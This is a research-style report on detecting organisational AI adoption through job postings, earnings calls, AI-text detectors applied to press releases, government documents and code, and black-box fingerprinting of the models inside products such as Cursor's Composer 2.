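*Organizational Technology Ladders* compares job postings with what companies tell investors on earnings calls, using transcripts from about 15,000 firms. A language model first discarded passages about market trends or AI products the firm sells, then judged whether the remaining passages showed the firm investing in generative AI, benefiting from it or having trouble with it. The model then checked that the quoted evidence was in the transcript and downgraded vague statements. Under these rules, giving GitHub Copilot to 5,000 developers counts, but saying "we are excited about AI" doesn't.

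For each broad industry, the study compared the share of firms that had adopted generative AI, according to their 2024 calls, with the share that had mentioned it in at least one job posting in the year to September 2024. Industries with a higher share on one measure tended to have a higher share on the other, with an R² of 45 percent (a correlation of about 0.67). This is fairly good agreement for two such different sources.

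The match between industry figures is much weaker evidence about individual firms. If a tenth of insurers advertised AI jobs and a different tenth discussed AI with investors, the industry figures would match perfectly even though no firm did both. The study's hand check of the transcripts doesn't resolve this either. It covered 25 passages for each technology and year, and the errors it found were used to improve the instructions, so it didn't test the finished method.

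An executive who describes an AI system on an earnings call has announced it. Firms that appear in both job postings and earnings calls are therefore the least useful for detecting unannounced integration. A monitor would learn more from firms that advertise for people to integrate AI but never mention AI to investors.

### Why exposure is not use

Some researchers score a job's *exposure* instead of searching for AI terms. Exposure is the extent to which AI could do or speed up the job's tasks, whether or not the employer uses it. Most exposure scores apply to a whole occupation, but Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, scored individual advertisements in a sample of 9.37 million from January 2021 to June 2025.

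One language model extracted between three and ten tasks from each advertisement. Another put every task into one of three classes. A task is in E1 if an ordinary AI tool could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. It is in E2 if that would require extra software built around the tool, and in E0 if AI wouldn't help enough. The score is

β = (share of tasks in E1) + 0.5 × (share of tasks in E2),

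where tasks that need specialised skills count twice as much as the rest. It runs from 0 to 1.

In one of the paper's examples, a shop assistant's job has seven tasks. The model rated AI as able to help enough with only one of them, monitoring stock and reporting shortages, which it labelled E2. That task has a weight of 2 out of a total of 11, so the score should be 0.5 × 2/11 = 0.09. The paper gives 0.07, which is the result if all seven tasks count equally. A technical consultant's job scored 0.87, but neither score shows whether the employer uses AI.

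The average exposure score peaked at 0.415 in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, fell to 0.378 during 2023 and then partly recovered. The model judged every task by the abilities of current AI tools, so a job from 2021 could get a high score for tools that its employer couldn't have bought. Exposure also fell in the year when firms began to adopt generative AI in large numbers, so a forecaster who treated it as a measure of use would have wrongly inferred that use was falling.

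Exposure is still useful for deciding where to look. *Organizational Technology Ladders* sorted firms into ten groups by exposure and found that hiring for generative AI skills increased with each step up in exposure. There are many exceptions, though. Indeed Hiring Lab found that job postings mentioned generative AI relatively often in scientific research and in arts and entertainment, where exposure was only moderate. It found few mentions in some highly exposed sectors, but cautioned that workers there might be using the tools anyway.

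Changes in exposure might also indicate AI use. Wang and colleagues attribute 52 percent of the decline in exposure after mid-2023 to firms advertising different jobs and 39 percent to different tasks within comparable jobs. The change in tasks is more interesting because if a law firm still hires paralegals but no longer asks them to summarise documents, software may be doing the summarising. Hosseini and Lichtinger found some evidence of this, since exposed tasks disappeared from junior jobs faster at flagged firms than at others. The effect was only marginally significant in most versions of the test, so changes in advertised tasks aren't yet a reliable way to detect AI.

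A fall in the number of jobs exposed to AI is even harder to interpret. *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand* (Cerina, Nobili and Rosso, 2026) found that junior postings in exposed occupations fell more than senior ones after ChatGPT's release, but the gap had opened in 2021–22, during the recovery from the pandemic, and the release did not visibly change it.

### Adoption without a new hire

For 2025, Liu and Webber report that 5.5 percent of firms in the Lightcast data posted a job requiring AI or machine-learning skills, while 10 percent of BTOS respondents said they used AI. The real gap is probably wider, because a firm counted if it posted one such job at any time in the year, whereas the BTOS figure covers only two weeks and comes from the old, narrower question. Liu and Webber think postings reflect particularly intensive use, since many people use AI at work even though it isn't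 in their job description.

Embedded features are the clearest case, and healthcare may be an example. Only 0.7 percent of health and social care firms had posted an integrator job by March 2025, the lowest share of any sector that Hosseini and Lichtinger list. Yet in BTOS, the sector's reported AI use was above the national average in September 2026. The two figures are eighteen months apart, so late adoption could explain part of the difference. But clinics can also buy AI ready-made. In March 2023 Nuance, a Microsoft subsidiary, launched a tool that writes clinical notes from conversations with patients, which a doctor's office can use without an AI engineer.

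The insurer didn't need to hire anyone for its claim summaries either, though the vendor may have needed an engineer. A job posting for that engineer would have been an excellent early warning, but only to someone who knew which insurers used the vendor's software.

Consultants cause a similar problem. Half of the ten companies that Lightcast lists as having the most generative AI postings are consulting or IT services firms: Accenture, Deloitte, KPMG, PwC and Cognizant. If a bank pays Accenture to connect a model to its loan files, the only job advertisement may be Accenture's. Hosseini and Lichtinger noticed that some of their integrators would be working on other firms' systems, but kept these jobs, reasoning that a company that sells AI integration very likely uses AI itself. That is reasonable, but it doesn't help identify the clients.

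A firm can also integrate AI without hiring, by using an outside vendor or training its existing staff. *Organizational Technology Ladders* found that, among earnings calls that discussed investments in generative AI, about a third mentioned outside vendors and 13 percent mentioned training programmes for employees. Some of these firms will have hired people as well.

### Unfilled jobs, slumps and stock phrases

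An advertisement may also describe work that never takes place. The firm may fail to find anyone, cancel the project or have posted the job mainly to look modern. Hosseini and Lichtinger raise the possibility of such "ghost" postings, and their figures allow a rough check. They say LinkedIn profiles added 34,387 firms to the 10,433 that had advertised, but this can't be right because their combined total is only 38,441. If 34,387 is the total number of firms identified from profiles, 6,379 firms were on both lists. In that case, about six in ten of the firms that advertised for an integrator also had a worker who described doing the job. The other firms may have had one too, since many people leave their job descriptions blank.

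Hiring slumps weaken the signal even when AI use is growing. American job openings fell by more than 30 percent after November 2022, according to a widely shared chart that Lodefalk (2026) discusses. If the average firm's 194 advertisements fell by 30 percent to 136, its chance of being flagged would drop from 18 to 13 percent with no change in its use of AI. Measuring AI's share of advertisements avoids this problem if postings for all jobs fall at the same rate, but they may not have. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that the occupations most exposed to AI are concentrated in industries sensitive to interest rates, and that postings for these occupations began to fall before ChatGPT's release.

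AI itself might reduce hiring too. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment at flagged firms fell by about 9 percent relative to other firms within six quarters, mostly because the flagged firms hired fewer people. A firm that recruits less, for whatever reason, posts fewer advertisements for a monitor to read.

The opposite error occurs when AI terms become standard wording in job advertisements. A company may add a sentence about its "AI-driven culture" to every advertisement, including those for cleaners. This is why so few of the keyword matches were integrator jobs. Employers also use AI to write advertisements, which could spread fashionable phrases further. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society (2025)* found AI-modified text in 3 to 4 percent of advertisements on LinkedIn. A monitor should therefore reread a sample of matches every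 few months. If the share that describes real AI work falls, some of the apparent growth is only a change in wording.

### How much warning?

Nobody appears to have measured the time between a firm advertising an integrator job and first using AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger use the date of the first advertisement as the date of adoption, but they acknowledge that a firm may start using generative AI earlier, or only several quarters later. Liu and Webber tested gaps of one, three, six and twelve months between a firm's AI postings and its later hiring, not its use of AI.

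The employment data provide some evidence about whether firms advertise integrator jobs before they start using AI seriously, but don't settle the question. When Hosseini and Lichtinger aligned firms by the date of their first integrator posting, junior employment was stable beforehand, began to fall about two quarters afterwards and was down 8 percent after eight quarters. If AI caused the fall, this timing would suggest that serious use often began some months after the posting. But across all the firms that ever advertised, junior employment started falling in early 2023, when, judging by the monthly counts, most of them hadn't yet posted an integrator job. The researchers suggest that firms cut hiring because they expected AI to take over some of the work. Some may instead have been using it already, in which case their postings came too late to serve as a warning.

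Slow publication can also easily erase any lead time that job advertisements provide. The May 2026 version of Hosseini and Lichtinger's paper covers advertisements only up to March 2025, and *Organizational Technology Ladders*, dated August 2026, stops at September 2024. A forecaster who wants early warning has to analyze the advertisements directly.

Existing data should be enough to measure the lead between job postings and adoption. OpenAI knows when each business customer adopted ChatGPT Enterprise, and its researchers have already matched some of those customers to public companies. Comparing these dates with each company's first advertisement for an integrator would show how often the advertisement came first, and by how many weeks. This comparison would cover only one product, and a firm may buy chatbot accounts long before it builds anything of its own. A better test would use the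 date of a firm's first regular API traffic, which is closer to the work integrators do.

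## Traces of AI in published text and code

In January 1954 Armen Alchian, an economist at the RAND Corporation, circulated a memo that correctly named the secret fuel of America's new hydrogen bomb. RAND's physicists had refused to tell him what it was. *The stock market speaks* (Newhard, 2014) describes how he looked up which companies made the candidate metals, such as beryllium, thorium and lithium, and asked a stockbroker for their share prices. Only the shares of the Lithium Corporation of America had risen sharply. Two days later RAND told him to withdraw the memo.

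Alchian was right, but his evidence was weaker than the story suggests. Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, collected the prices again from old newspapers and found that Lithium Corporation's gains in late 1953 were statistically significant, but not at the usual 5 percent level if the baseline period ended in June instead of July. A rival explanation is that some investors knew in advance about the company's 30 November report, which showed revenue per share eight times higher than the year before. If orders for the bomb programme produced that revenue, the two explanations are the same, but the share price alone couldn't show whether they did.

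Traces of AI in public text and code have the same weaknesses. They stand out only against a baseline from before people used AI, and something other than AI may have caused them. Their advantage is that they appear without anyone answering a survey, paying a bill or advertising a job.

### Why a collection is easier to judge than a document

One way to measure AI writing is to classify each document as human or machine-written and count the results, but classifiers' error rates depend on who wrote the text. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information* (Liang, 2026) describes a test in which seven widely used detectors flagged more than half of English exam essays by non-native speakers as AI-written, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. When ChatGPT rewrote its own college admission essays in more literary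 language, the highest detection rate fell from 100 to 13 percent. Those essays came from an early version of ChatGPT, and detectors have improved since.

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, skipped the classification and estimated the AI-written share of a whole collection directly. Call that share *a*. For each text *x*, let *H*(*x*) be the probability that a human would write it and *M*(*x*) the probability that a machine would. The estimate is the value of *a* that maximises the sum, over all the texts, of

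log[(1 − *a*)*H*(*x*) + *aM*(*x*)].

In other words, it is the share that makes the actual collection most likely.

Nobody can calculate the probability of a whole text, so the researchers assumed that a sentence's probability depends only on which adjectives it contains and which it lacks. For human texts, they used pre-ChatGPT reviews of AI conference papers. For machine texts, they had a language model review papers under the same instructions. They counted how often each adjective appeared in sentences of each kind. Some adjectives are strong evidence of AI use. In reviews for one 2024 conference, "meticulous" was about 35 times as common as before, and "commendable" about ten times.

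A small example shows why this can work when nobody can judge a single document. Suppose "meticulous" appears in 1 percent of human sentences and 10 percent of machine sentences. In a collection of 10,000 sentences it appears in 280, or 2.8 percent. The best estimate of *a* then satisfies

0.01(1 − *a*) + 0.10*a* = 0.028,

which gives *a* = 0.2, or 2,000 machine sentences. Yet the word is a poor guide to any one of them. Humans wrote 80 of the 280 sentences that contain it, and 1,800 of the machine sentences don't contain it at all.

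The margin of error shrinks as the collection grows. In this example, the 95 percent margin is about 4 percentage points with 10,000 sentences but about 36 points with 100, which makes the estimate useless for a single press release. Using many adjectives at once narrows the margin.

The estimate also depends on how often people use "meticulous" in their own writing. If they pick it up from AI text and start using it in 1.5 percent of their sentences, the estimate for a collection with no machine writing would be 5.6 percent.

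Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures of human and machine reviews in known proportions. The estimates were off by less than 2.4 percentage points, while the best competing detector was off by as much as 11.2 points on conferences it hadn't trained on. For real reviews from ICLR, a large AI conference, the method estimated an AI share of 1.6 percent before ChatGPT and 10.6 percent afterwards. Having ChatGPT correct a review's spelling and grammar barely raised the estimate, but when ChatGPT expanded a reviewer's notes into full sentences, the method counted the result as AI text.

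### Press releases and job advertisements up to 2024

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, by some of the same researchers, applied this method to 537,413 company press releases, 687,241 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and job advertisements. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the method attributed 2 to 3 percent of the text in press releases to AI, along with 1.5 percent in complaints and 0 to 2 percent in small firms' job advertisements. Nearly all of these attributions must be false positives.

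The estimates began to rise three or four months after ChatGPT's release. By December 2023 they reached 24.3 percent on Newswire, a service that distributes press releases, and 16.4 percent on its competitor PRNewswire. The estimate for complaints reached 17.7 percent in August 2024. Few of the companies that issued the press releases are likely to have told readers they used AI, which would make this unannounced use on a large scale.

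The method still overestimates at these higher levels. In tests on Newswire releases, a true share of 20 percent gave an estimate of 22.6, and a true share of 22.5 percent gave 25.0. The last Newswire estimate, 23.8 percent in September 2024, therefore corresponds to a true share of about 21 percent. The researchers nonetheless suggest treating their results as a lower bound, because the method can't reliably detect AI text that people have edited heavily, which leads to an undercount of unknown size.

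Even an accurate estimate of the share of text written by AI doesn't show what share of firms used it. If AI wrote a fifth of the text in press releases, every company might have used it for a fifth of each release, or a fifth of the companies might have used it for entire releases. The AI user may also be an outside public-relations agency that wrote the release for the company.

In small firms' job advertisements, AI accounted for an estimated 14.1 percent of the text from firms founded after 2015 and 4.0 percent from those founded before 1980. Across all employers the figure was 3 to 4 percent, because large firms post most of the advertisements. The Census Bureau's survey shows the opposite pattern, with large firms reporting more AI use than small ones. Large employers' advertisements likely contain less AI text because these employers reuse old advertisements and have staff to write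 new ones, so the text of an advertisement is a poor guide to AI use elsewhere in the company.

All these series levelled off in late 2023 or grew slowly afterwards. Perhaps everyone who wanted AI help with writing already had it, or perhaps newer models wrote text that was harder to detect. The researchers couldn't rule out either. When they generated their machine texts with a model from August 2024 instead of an older one, the estimates for press releases rose slightly, which suggests that the choice of model explains at least a little of the plateau. Anyone using the method today would have to generate new machine texts with current models, and do so again whenever newer models come out.

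Newer measurements cover other kinds of text. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) cites work by Ansari and colleagues, who ran several detectors on more than 40,000 news articles and found a substantial rise in AI use, with local and college newspapers adopting it most aggressively. It also cites informal analyses from March 2026 by Denain, of the research group Epoch AI, which covered clinical trial registrations, prepared remarks on earnings calls and federal court opinions. Denain found little sign of AI in companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Lawyers review those filings closely and reuse much of the previous year's wording, so a low score there is weak evidence of whether the company uses AI.

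### Ten streams of government documents

Atkinson and O'Bryan looked for AI writing in 3,068 documents from ten American and Chinese government sources. They compared documents from 2024 to April 2026 with a baseline from 2021. They used Pangram, a commercial detector that splits a document into passages, classifies each one and reports the fraction that AI wrote. Pangram's developer helped fund the study, but independent evaluations have rated Pangram the best commercial detector.

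| Source | Documents from 2026 | AI-written share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PLA Daily*, commentary | 100 | 14% | 9–21% |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | 100 | 13% | 7–19% |
| Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology | 42 | 11% | 2–21% |
| *Military Review*, a US Army journal | 35 | 10% | 4–17% |
| News from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | 13 | 8% | 0–20% |
| Federal Register, documents on AI | 86 | 1% | 0–3% |
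| China's State Council, documents on AI | 19 | 1% | 0–2% |
| Official commentary on Chinese AI policy | 100 | 1% | 0–2% |
| Other Chinese ministries, documents on AI | 65 | 0% | 0–1% |
| White House science office (OSTP) | 5 | 0% | 0–0% |

The baselines were close to zero. By 2026 the first four sources had a statistically significant signal, but DARPA's interval touches zero. Averaged across sources, the AI-written share in 2026 was 7 percent for China (interval 2 to 12 percent) and 5 percent for the United States (1 to 11 percent). The intervals overlap too much to tell which government uses AI more.

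Atkinson and O'Bryan point out that the American signal comes from publications at some distance from policymaking, while two of the strongest Chinese sources, the internet regulator and the science ministry, make technology policy themselves. This contrast rests partly on the White House science office, which contributed only five documents for 2026. Its error interval of 0 to 0 is an artefact of resampling the documents, since resampling five zeros always gives zero. Even if 45 percent of the office's documents contained AI text, a sample of five would include none of them about one time in twenty.

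The type of document may explain the scores better than its closeness to policy does. Formal rules and notices scored near zero in both countries, presumably because they follow fixed wording and many people review them. The internet regulator's documents include news items and commentary as well as rules, and the science ministry's are briefings on its work. Press staff using a chatbot could account for most of the signal in both. The official commentaries on Chinese AI policy don't fit this explanation, though, since they are essays and scored only 1 percent.

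The most striking case is *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, whose AI-written share rose from 1 percent in 2024 to 16 percent in 2025, the year in which PLA tenders began to name DeepSeek. Two independent sources therefore suggest that the military was taking up language models at about that time. But the newspaper is evidence only that commentators use models to draft columns, not that military units use them for tasks such as analysing flight paths.

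The method is still a useful complement to the American AI inventories, which leave out the Defense Department, because DARPA and the US Army publish text that anyone can test. Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest running it every month on a fixed set of sources, with selection rules set in advance, and treating a jump as a reason to search procurement records or interview people. The evidence doesn't support concluding much more than that from a jump.

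### How much code AI writes

Programmers publish much of their code on GitHub, a website that records the author and date of every change, or *commit*. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions (self-contained blocks of code) in the programming language Python. The human-written examples came mostly from 2018, before capable AI models existed. For each one, a language model described the function in English and a second model wrote a new function from the description, so the classifier learned from pairs of functions that did nearly the same thing. Given one AI function and one human function that it hadn't seen before, it rated the AI function as more likely to be AI-written about 96 percent of the time.

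According to Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, the AI-written share of new Python functions in the United States rose from about 5 percent in 2022 to 29 percent at the end of 2024. France was at 24 percent, Germany at 23, India at 20, Russia at 15 and China at 12. The Chinese figure is the least reliable, because many Chinese programmers use Gitee instead of GitHub. *Science* published the final version of the underlying study in January 2026.

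The American share was about zero in 2020, so false positives can't explain much of the later rise. The share also jumped after the releases of GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4, which is what we'd expect if AI caused the rise. But the study covers only public Python code, and it came out a year after its data end. The measurements from 2026 use a different kind of trace that doesn't need a classifier.

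### Agents that sign their commits

Many coding agents (AI agents that write software) leave explicit marks. Claude Code adds a line to its commits that lists Claude as a co-author, and *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) found 7.8 million such commits in 13 months. Agents also leave configuration files. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, used both kinds of mark to estimate that 22.2 percent of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted a coding agent by 21 February 2026. The follow-up study, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), found agents "already ubiquitous" in its sample of newly created projects.

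Other researchers have tracked the share of contributions that carry such marks. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) and *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) count commits. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) and AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) count pull requests, proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. The newest figure comes from a small tracker, Amplifying (2026), which samples the latest public pull requests on GitHub.

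| Source | What it covers | Earlier reading | Later reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* | Commits, excluding bots | 1.6%, December 2025 | 6.7%, March 2026 |
| *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* | Commits to 5,682 widely used repositories | 0.48%, August 2025 | 5.32%, July 2026 |
| AI World | Pull requests to 1 million critical repositories | 2%, October 2025 | 10%, May 2026 |
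| *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* | Pull requests to about 1,000 repositories | 3.0%, last quarter of 2025 | 16.8%, second quarter of 2026 |
| Amplifying | The 1,990 most recent public pull requests | None | 17.8%, 1 December 2026 |

The four sources that measured signed contributions twice all show them multiplying within a year. Their levels differ because they cover different projects and count different marks. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* illustrates this with two figures for the first half of 2026. The analyst firm RedMonk looked for two kinds of mark in fifteen large projects and found AI in under 1 percent of commits, while a search for four kinds of mark in 5,682 repositories found it in 4.13 percent. A forecaster should therefore follow one series over time and never join two.

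Most AI-written code carries no signature, which explains why these figures are lower than the 29 percent of new American Python functions that Daniotti and colleagues had already attributed to AI in 2024. Robbes and colleagues note that code-completion tools leave no explicit trace, and neither does code copied from a chatbot. Signed commits therefore give only a minimum for the amount of AI-written code. Their growth reflects both an increase in AI-written code and a switch from tools that don't sign to agents that do, so they could become more common even without that increase.

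The marks also depend heavily on one product, Claude Code, which accounts for 83 percent of the agent output that Amplifying could attribute. If Anthropic stopped adding the co-author line by default, most of these series would fall steeply overnight, even if programmers used AI as much as before. Anyone who follows them should check the agents' release notes before explaining a sudden change.

Despite these faults, data from signed commits are available unusually quickly. A signed commit is public as soon as the programmer uploads it, and Amplifying updates its index daily, whereas even the BTOS results take more than two weeks to appear. Signed commits can also show AI use at a particular company if its engineers publish code under its name. But most companies keep most of their code private, so coverage is poor outside open-source software.

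### Drafting is not deciding

All of these traces show that AI helped to write something, not that an organisation has built AI into its work. If a press officer uses a free chatbot, a company's published text can show strong traces of AI even though the company has not integrated it. Software written by AI may contain no AI features, and programmers can write AI features without AI's help. Code that sends requests to an AI company's API would be better evidence of integration, but outsiders can search for it only in public code.

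The opposite error, missing AI that is in use, is more serious for early warning. AI that classifies, routes or decides may produce no prose. If the insurer's claims software began using AI to decide which claims to pay immediately and which to investigate, policyholders would still get the same standard letters. A text detector would find no sign of AI in them, even though this use affects policyholders far more than a summary does.

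Editing weakens the traces further. Organisations with the most to lose from a badly worded document probably edit the most, so they will appear to use less AI than they do. Atkinson and O'Bryan also warn that monitoring could encourage governments to hide their use of AI. Rewriting the drafts, or asking a model to rewrite them, might be enough to hide it. A falling score is therefore poor evidence that an organisation has stopped using AI.

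Comparisons between languages are weaker still. Pangram performs well on Chinese in its developer's own tests, but this has little independent confirmation, and most of the other text studies cover mainly English. A difference in measured AI use between a Chinese ministry and an American one may therefore come from the detector. A change within one ministry's documents is better evidence if the detector and the type of document stay the same.

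Text detectors of this kind don't identify which model wrote a passage, so they couldn't show whether *PLA Daily* uses DeepSeek or an American model. Claude Code's signature does include the model's name, such as "claude-opus-4", but that is only the model that helped write the code. The finished product may run on a different one.

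## Identifying the AI model inside a product

Working out which model a finished product runs on is a separate problem. In March 2026, Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, launched a model called Composer 2 and presented it as its own, without mentioning the Chinese model underneath. A programmer identified the underlying model within hours.

### How an outsider identified Composer 2

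The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reported that Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own test, compared with 44.2 for its predecessor and 58.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat's *Cursor's new coding model Composer 2 is here* reported that Cursor credited the gains to its first run of continued pretraining. Continued pretraining means giving an existing model further general training, so this was a clue that Composer 2 was built on an existing model. Cursor's announcement didn't name that model.

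A developer who posts on X as Fynn found the name of the model behind Cursor's Composer 2 in Cursor's network traffic. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, Fynn set up a debug proxy, a program that sits between an application and the servers it contacts and displays the data passing through. One outgoing request contained the model's ID, which pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

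This method is quick and needs no statistics, but it worked only because a recognisable name appeared where a user could read it. If Cursor had given the model a meaningless ID, Fynn could not have identified the model from the request. Many products don't expose the request. In the insurance example, a claims handler's computer contacts only the vendor's servers, which then send the request to the AI company, so a proxy on the handler's machine would never intercept it.

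Moonshot soon responded with a public statement, which Willison (2026) reproduced on 20 March. Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor had access to Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks, a company that hosts models, under an authorised commercial partnership. So at least three companies apparently knew which model was inside Composer 2, while most of Cursor's users did not.

Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president for developer education, confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi and said the base model accounted for about a quarter of its compute, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). The Decoder reported that the quarter referred only to pretraining compute, which would make Kimi's share of the total smaller. Cursor then published a fuller account, *A technical report on Composer 2*, in which Rush names Kimi K2.5 as the base and describes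 two phases of further training, first on text with an emphasis on code and then by trial and error in realistic coding sessions.

Cursor (since renamed Grok Build) states openly on its page for the next version, Composer 2.5, that it used the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint (a saved version of a model). According to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*, 85 percent of the compute went into Cursor's own further training. The company is also training a much larger model from scratch, so a later product may contain no Chinese model.

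The speed of the discovery is encouraging, but the model inside Cursor was unusually easy to identify. The investor Tunguz put Cursor's users at over a million a day, and nearly all of them must be programmers, many of whom know how to inspect network traffic. Claims software has far fewer users with that skill. Nobody knows how many other products use undisclosed models that haven't been discovered, so we can't tell from the Composer case how long discovery usually takes.

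### The House investigation

The public learned that Airbnb used Qwen because the company's chief executive, Brian Chesky, mentioned it. Guests who wrote to Airbnb's support assistant had no obvious way to tell.

Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the two House committees that produced the November report on Chinese models, opened their investigation on 29 April 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) gave the growing use of cheap Chinese models as the reason. The chairmen wrote first to Anysphere and Airbnb and added DoorDash in July (Constantin, *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*, 2026). The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) announced the results on 20 November.

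The committees could ask the companies for documents, a source that outside researchers lack. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, investigators read written answers and internal evaluation records, and the three companies briefed them. They also received classified briefings and held closed-door meetings with federal agencies, industry representatives and academics.

This produced unusually good information about how heavily companies use the models. Airbnb uses one customised Qwen model to summarise support cases and another to run an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. Anysphere told the committees that it "plans to explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, though Constantin notes that it had made no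 decision and set no timetable.

The investigation is much weaker evidence for the committees' conclusion that use of such models is widespread but hard to track. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the committees called the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive", which is fair. The investigation began with two companies already known to use Chinese models, so finding them there is no evidence of how common they are in the rest of the economy.

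Even a small random sample would have been more informative. Suppose the committees had written to fifty companies drawn at random from a list of large employers, and ten had reported using a Chinese model. The committees could then have estimated that 20 percent of the listed companies used one, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

The chairmen compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. Smalley reports that they warned removing the models could also take years. DoorDash's evidence partly supports the comparison. The company told the committees that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most of its other uses almost at once. A company that calls a model through a standard interface can often replace it by changing a setting and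 testing the results, while a radio on a mast has to be physically replaced.

### Why companies choose these models

The committees concede much of the commercial case for Chinese models, finding that cost, customisation and near-frontier performance were driving adoption. Bot Mutiny reports that the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones, in the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed.

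Tunguz gives another reason. When Composer 2 came out, the leading American open models were on average eight months old, while their Chinese counterparts were seven weeks old. A company that wanted to build on a recent open model therefore had little choice but to use a Chinese one. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that buyers pay less for these models than OpenAI or Anthropic charge, and can host and customise them themselves.

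Airbnb told Reuters that it uses a limited number of Chinese models and runs them only through approved American service providers, which keep its data separate and protected. That is a good answer to the fear that customers' messages will end up in China, because the developer of an open-weight model receives nothing from a copy that runs elsewhere. But hosting the models in America wouldn't change how they behave, which is the committees' other concern. The committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics.

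Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, sides with the chairmen. He told Smalley that companies will "as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money. The committees and their critics agree that saving money is the incentive, which suggests that unannounced Chinese models are most likely to be found in routine, high-volume work such as summarising calls, where small savings add up and customers never ask which model was used.

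Government pressure could make Chinese models inside products harder to find. Three people told Reuters, in a story that The Jerusalem Post republished, that the administration's idea of requiring website notices was meant to discourage companies from using Chinese models without restricting the models themselves. A company that expects public criticism for an honest notice has a reason to describe its models vaguely, for instance by listing only the American product it built on a Chinese model.

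### How model fingerprinting works

*Model fingerprinting* means inferring which AI model is behind an interface from its responses, and it may work even when the model's name is hidden. *AdaptPrint* (2026) separates white-box methods, which need the model's weights or internal states, from black-box methods, which need only questions and answers. Outsiders investigating a commercial product nearly always have to use a black-box method.

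The monitor first chooses a set of queries. Asking for the capital of France is useless, because every model gives the same answer. Asking for a random-looking string of digits may be better, since models differ in the patterns they produce. Some methods use queries designed to identify one model, while others use the same queries for every model.

Next, the monitor sends the queries to the product, records the answers and converts them into a signature, such as a list of numbers that describe their wording. The monitor then does the same for known models and calculates how similar each model's signature is to the product's. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the monitor declares a match.

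*Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) describes the procedure formally. An auditor sends queries *q*₁ to *q*ₙ to an interface *f*_api, collects the responses *r*₁ to *r*ₙ and applies a decision rule *g* to judge whether *f*_api is the target model *f*_target. Methods differ mainly in how they choose the queries and in *g*. Sending more queries makes the result more reliable but costs more, because the auditor pays for every call.

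The threshold needs more care as the list of candidate models grows. Suppose the monitor compares a product with 50 known models, none of which is the right one, and each comparison has a 1 percent chance of a false match. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − 0.99^50 = 0.39.

To reduce the chance of any false match across the 50 models to about 5 percent, the monitor would need a threshold strict enough for each comparison to produce a false match only one time in a thousand. That would also make the test miss more real matches. Choosing the most similar model is worse, because one of the 50 will always be the most similar, even if the product runs on a model that isn't on the list.

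### Recognising a modified model

Composer 2 would have been hard to identify by fingerprinting, because Cursor built it by extensively retraining Kimi K2.5. Identifying it would have meant testing whether one model descends from another, which Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) tried to do in *SetPrint*. Their method makes a small change to each query and records how both models' answers change. It then subtracts each model's average change and compares what remains, one altered query at a time.

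A simplified example shows why subtracting the average can help. Suppose the monitor measures only the length of the answer and alters a query in three ways.

| Model | Change in length, in words | Average | Change relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown product | +30, +10, +20 | +20 | +10, −10, 0 |
| Candidate A | +50, +30, +40 | +40 | +10, −10, 0 |
| Candidate B | +20, +10, +30 | +20 | 0, −10, +10 |

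By raw word count, the product looks more like candidate B, which never differs from it by more than 10 words, while candidate A always differs by 20. After subtracting the averages, the product matches A exactly. This could happen if the product's developer had trained A to give shorter answers without changing how it reacts to particular words.

Han and colleagues found that SetPrint consistently outperformed earlier training-free black-box methods on LeaFBench, a standard set of test cases. But a monitor can't infer from a benchmark ranking how often a match will be right for a commercial product. Products add hidden instructions, look up company documents and refuse off-topic questions. Some also use several models. Airbnb uses both American and Chinese models, so two questions to the same assistant might conceivably reach different developers' models.

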